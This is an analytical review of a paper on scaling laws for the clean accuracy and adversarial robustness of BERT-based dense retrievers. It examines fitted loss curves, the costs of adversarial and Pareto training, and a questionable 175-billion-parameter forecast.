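Liu and colleagues started from 24 versions of BERT that Google had published, with 0.5 million to about 87 million parameters, not counting the table that turns words into vectors. They trained models of different sizes on all of the MS MARCO training data, then trained the largest one on samples of 30,000 to 480,000 query-passage pairs. They repeated both experiments in Chinese with the ERNIE models and the T2Ranking dataset.

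To the results for model size they fitted the curve

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the contrastive entropy. The exponent $\mu$ determines how quickly the loss falls, and $M$ sets the scale. The floor $\delta$ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. With $\mu=0.55$, doubling the size removes 32% of the loss above the floor. The curve for data has the same form, with the number of training pairs in place of $N$.

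Fang and colleagues attribute the floor to missing labels and disagreements about what counts as relevant. For clean MS MARCO queries, they found an exponent of 0.53 and a floor of 0.04, almost the same as the newer study's 0.55 and 0.05.

Liu and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution robustness, measured as the average loss on the BEIR datasets without training on them. This loss fitted the curve as well as the clean loss did, which is a little surprising because Fang and colleagues had also tried tests on unfamiliar text and left them out as unstable. The data curve also kept its shape when a language model or another automatic method wrote the training queries, although queries from people gave the best results.

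### Does data help robustness more?

Liu and colleagues write that more data improves robustness more than effectiveness. But on MS MARCO, the fitted exponent for data is 0.83 for out-of-distribution robustness and 1.11 for clean queries, which seems to imply the opposite. Evaluating the fitted curves at both ends of the tested range shows where the claim holds.

| Training pairs | Clean loss | Loss on unfamiliar text |
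|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.148 | 0.281 |
| 480,000 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| Reduction | 0.094 (63%) | 0.181 (64%) |

The additional data helps more on unfamiliar text only in absolute terms. It reduces the loss there by about twice as much as on clean queries, but that loss was about twice as high to begin with, so the proportional reductions are about the same. If we count only the loss above the floor, clean queries benefit more, with a 95% reduction compared with 90% for unfamiliar text.

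The MS MARCO results don't support the companion claim that model size matters more for clean accuracy. The size curves for clean queries and unfamiliar text both have an exponent of 0.55 and a floor of 0.05. From the smallest model to the largest, the loss falls by 77% on clean queries and 78% on unfamiliar text.

The Chinese results do fit the claim. Between 10 and 100 million parameters, the clean loss falls by 63% and the loss on unfamiliar text by only 27%, mainly because the fitted curve for unfamiliar text never drops below 0.96, however large the model. That minimum is hard to believe, because the curve for data puts the same loss at 0.75 for the largest Chinese model with 480,000 pairs.

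### Attacked lists

For the adversarial test, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 queries and attacked nine passages for each, one from every block of a hundred between ranks 100 and 1,000. They replaced words with synonyms, as PRADA does.

Retrievers with standard training tended to do better under attack as their size or training data grew, but so irregularly that Liu and colleagues give no fitted curve. They suggest that each attack exploits weaknesses specific to one model. After adversarial training with PIAT, the results became much more regular. The fitted curve explained 91% of the variation with model size and 99.5% of the variation with data.

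Something similar may be true of language models that classify text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training.

The losses on attacked and clean lists are not comparable because the attacked lists contain nine competing passages and the clean lists contain 256. A model that scored every passage the same would have a loss of 2.3 on the attacked lists and 5.5 on the clean ones. This is why the largest adversarially trained model appears to do better under attack (a loss of 0.22) than on clean queries (0.40).

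### The clean cost does not shrink with size

The clean losses before and after adversarial training are a fairer comparison, since both use 256 random passages. They suggest a very large cost.

| Fitted clean loss on MS MARCO | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, all data, from the curve for size | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Floor as model size grows | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Largest model, 480,000 pairs, from the curve for data | 0.05 | 0.29 |
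| Floor as data grows | 0.05 | 0.28 |

With standard training, the relevant passage's typical share approaches 95% as the model grows, but with adversarial training it approaches only 68%. Making the largest adversarially trained model ten times larger would lower its clean loss only from 0.40 to 0.38. The smallest model with standard training already has a lower clean loss, 0.28, with about 170 times fewer parameters. According to these fits, neither a larger model nor more data eliminates the drop in accuracy from adversarial training. The paper has no curve for plain adversarial training in which model size and data grow together, so it doesn't settle the theoretical argument that robust models need more examples.

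The exact numbers are uncertain. The first and third rows describe nearly the same model, but its clean loss after adversarial training is 0.40 in the first and 0.29 in the third. The figures for attacked lists differ even more, at 0.22 and 0.09.

The result also conflicts with the first test of PIAT, in which the same method slightly improved the clean MRR of rerankers. The conflict may arise because this study measures loss, which can rise without any change in ranking. For example, if all 256 irrelevant passages had the same score, shrinking the relevant passage's lead by 24% would raise the loss from 0.064 to 0.398, the whole difference for the largest model, and every passage would keep its rank. PIAT trains a model to react less to changes in a passage, which could easily shrink the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues report no MRR for these retrievers, so we can't tell how much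 the higher loss would affect the results a user sees. Computing MRR for the trained models would take little effort and would be the most useful addition to the study.

The training may differ as well. For rerankers, PIAT's adversarial loss ignores relevance labels, but a later part of the scaling paper uses a pairwise loss on adversarial data. If the models in the table were also trained with that pairwise loss, their training resembled vanilla adversarial training, which did lower the rerankers' clean MRR.

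A shortage of unaltered examples probably doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. In some of the paper's experiments, adversarial examples replaced up to half of the ordinary training data. But on the curve for standard training, halving the data from 480,000 pairs to 240,000 raises the clean loss only from 0.055 to 0.060.

Nor do retrievers always lose this much, since training on token swaps hardly lowered the clean nDCG of Tamber and colleagues' retrievers.

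### The Pareto frontier

Size and data are not the only things a search engine's engineers can change. Liu and colleagues also compared four ways of training retrievers:

- Standard training uses random irrelevant passages.
- Hard-negative training mixes in irrelevant passages that BM25 ranks highly.
- Denoising training adds random noise to documents.
- Adversarial training uses PIAT.

They also tried a lighter version of each of the last three, which kept more of the ordinary data. Their robustness score averages the loss on BEIR and the loss on attacked MS MARCO lists, so a method that copes well with unfamiliar text but poorly with attacks can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

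Hard-negative training beat standard training on both clean accuracy and robustness. Denoising was more robust than hard-negative training but less accurate on clean queries. Adversarial training was the most robust but did poorly on clean queries.

A model is Pareto efficient if every alternative that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such models. Suppose model A scores 0.60 for clean accuracy and 0.30 for robustness, B scores 0.50 and 0.50, and C scores 0.45 and 0.40. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't because B scores higher on both measures.

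By this definition, adversarial training is on the Pareto frontier of the four methods because none of the others is more robust. Hard-negative training is also on it because it performs best on clean queries. Only standard training is clearly off the frontier. Yet Liu and colleagues say most of these methods deviate from Pareto efficiency because they overemphasise one goal. They seem to mean that the methods are unbalanced, but an unbalanced method can still be Pareto efficient. The operator of a search engine that is rarely attacked may reasonably prefer the unbalanced model with the best accuracy on clean queries.

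The comparison suggests that hard-negative training is a better baseline than standard training for studies of adversarial training. Harder negatives also improved clean accuracy in the experiments with RoDR, so a defence that beats standard training may still perform worse than hard-negative training, which needs no attacks.

### Adjusting the loss weight during training

Liu and colleagues then proposed Pareto training. Like PIAT, it adds a robustness loss $\ell_R$ and a clean loss $\ell_E$, here with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. But PIAT keeps the weight fixed, whereas Pareto training changes it after every step:

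$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta\left(\frac{\ell_E}{\ell_R}-\frac{1}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is 0.1, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 is clipped to the nearer limit. Liu and colleagues estimated the balanced point from the earlier comparison, and the starting weight $\omega_0$ is the ratio of robustness to effectiveness at that point.

If $\omega_0$ is 0.5, the rule targets a clean loss twice as large as the robustness loss. If the clean loss is 0.4 and the robustness loss is 0.1, the ratio is 4 instead of 2. The weight on robustness then drops by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3, and training shifts toward clean queries. If the ratio stayed at 4, the weight would reach zero after three steps. Standard training in this study takes 10,000 steps, so the rule can react very quickly, and much of the training may use only one of the two losses.

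In the paper's plots, Pareto training comes close to the estimated frontier. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with the same loss at several fixed weights, so the benefit may come from a well-chosen average weight rather than from continually adjusting the weight. They also say the gain needs no additional resources, although finding $\omega_0$ first required training models with all the other methods.

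### Where the factor of 2.5 comes from

The claimed gain in scaling efficiency comes from a forecast, not from a comparison of trained models. Liu and colleagues fitted a joint curve for model size $N$ and the number of training pairs $n$:

$$L(N,n)=\left[\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu/\eta}+\frac{D}{n}\right]^{\eta}+\delta$$

(In this formula, $\eta$ is the exponent for data, not the step size above.) They combined the curve with a cost formula to work out what a $5,000 budget could buy. Each training pair costs $0.60 and each parameter $0.43, and training adds a negligible amount.

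The cost of $0.43 per parameter comes from Fang and colleagues, who assumed that the model would have to encode 30 trillion web pages, an estimate of the size of Google's index. At that price, $5,000 pays for at most 11,600 parameters, even if none of it goes to data. The smallest model trained in the study was 43 times larger, so the 2.5-fold gain refers to untrained models that are too small for anyone to use.

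The next table puts three cases into the fitted joint curves. The first is one way of spending the $5,000.

| Parameters and training pairs | Clean loss, standard | Clean loss, Pareto | Robustness loss, standard | Robustness loss, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 4,750 | 2.7 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 million and 480,000 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 87 million and 480,000 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

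In the first case, Pareto training is worse on both measures, and its clean loss is far above the 5.5 of a model that can't tell passages apart. The clean-loss axis in the paper's own plot of these forecasts runs from 10 to 100,000. The curve was fitted to real retrievers and evidently doesn't give meaningful forecasts for models this small.

The factor of 2.5 is probably the ratio of the model-size exponents in the two robustness curves, which are 0.25 for Pareto training and 0.10 for standard training. A larger exponent means the loss falls faster as the model grows, not that the loss is lower or that the same result takes 2.5 times fewer resources.

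The last row of the table is much better evidence for the method. For the largest model, Pareto training cuts the robustness loss by more than half and raises the clean loss by only 9%. Its fitted clean floor is 0.03, compared with 0.04 for standard training, so the increase in clean loss would disappear at around 150 million parameters. If plain adversarial training does have a floor of 0.38, the loss weight matters far more to clean accuracy than model size. However, all of this depends on a joint curve that isn't very accurate. It puts the largest standard model's clean loss at 0.095, whereas the two separate curves put it at 0.064 and 0.055.

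### A forecast for 175 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both clean accuracy and robustness by 10% over Llama2Vec, a 7-billion-parameter retriever, would require ten times as much training data and a model the size of GPT-4, which they give as 175 billion parameters. This estimate is an extrapolation far beyond the largest model they trained.

OpenAI has not published that number. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explicitly withholds the size of the model, and the source cited for the figure is a 2022 announcement of ChatGPT. (The older GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.)

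The forecast would be doubtful even with the right name. A model of 175 billion parameters is 2,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiments, and the paper's curves give conflicting predictions beyond that range. According to the curve for size alone, a 7-billion-parameter model is already within about 2.5% of the floor for clean loss, so making it larger could not lower the loss by 10%. According to the joint curve, the larger model and the additional data would lower it by 18%.

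Small models can also be a poor guide to large ones because the effect of size can depend on the training method. *Scaling Sparse and Dense Retrieval in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Zeng, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) compared retrievers with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Clean accuracy clearly improved with size when the models were trained with a contrastive loss, but models trained by distillation performed about the same at all three sizes. *ScalingNote* (2024) did fit the same kind of power law to retrievers built on language models, including one with 7 billion parameters, but only for clean queries.

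### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with adversarial training. The closest later study of the clean part is by Fu and Zhan, who trained five sizes of BERT on seven amounts of MS MARCO data and continued each run until its test loss stopped improving. The type of joint curve used in the scaling paper fitted their results worst of the three they tried, explaining 88% of the variation. A simple product of powers explained 99%:

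$$L(N,n)=100\,N^{-0.16}\,n^{-0.21}$$

All three curves had a fitted floor of zero, so the floor of 0.05 for standard training may depend on how long the models trained and which model sizes and amounts of data the researchers included.

Fu and Zhan also found that training takes more steps with smaller models and larger datasets. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 steps throughout their standard setup. If adversarially trained retrievers take longer to learn, part of their high clean loss may come from stopping too early. Training a few of them for 50,000 steps would test this.

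The best later evidence on robustness comes from Li and colleagues, who compared three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding without adding a defence. On Natural Questions, misspelled queries lowered nDCG@10 by 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, the success rate of corpus poisoning fell from 25.1% to 11.0% from the smaller model to the larger. However, the 4-billion-parameter model resisted poisoning on Natural Questions slightly better than the largest one.

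In this family, the larger models also rank clean text better, so choosing a larger one improves both accuracy and robustness. But size predicted robustness poorly across families, and Li and colleagues advise against inferring one from the other. We also can't tell from their results whether adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less in a large retriever than in a small one. Testing this would require training each size with and without attacks and reporting clean MRR for both.
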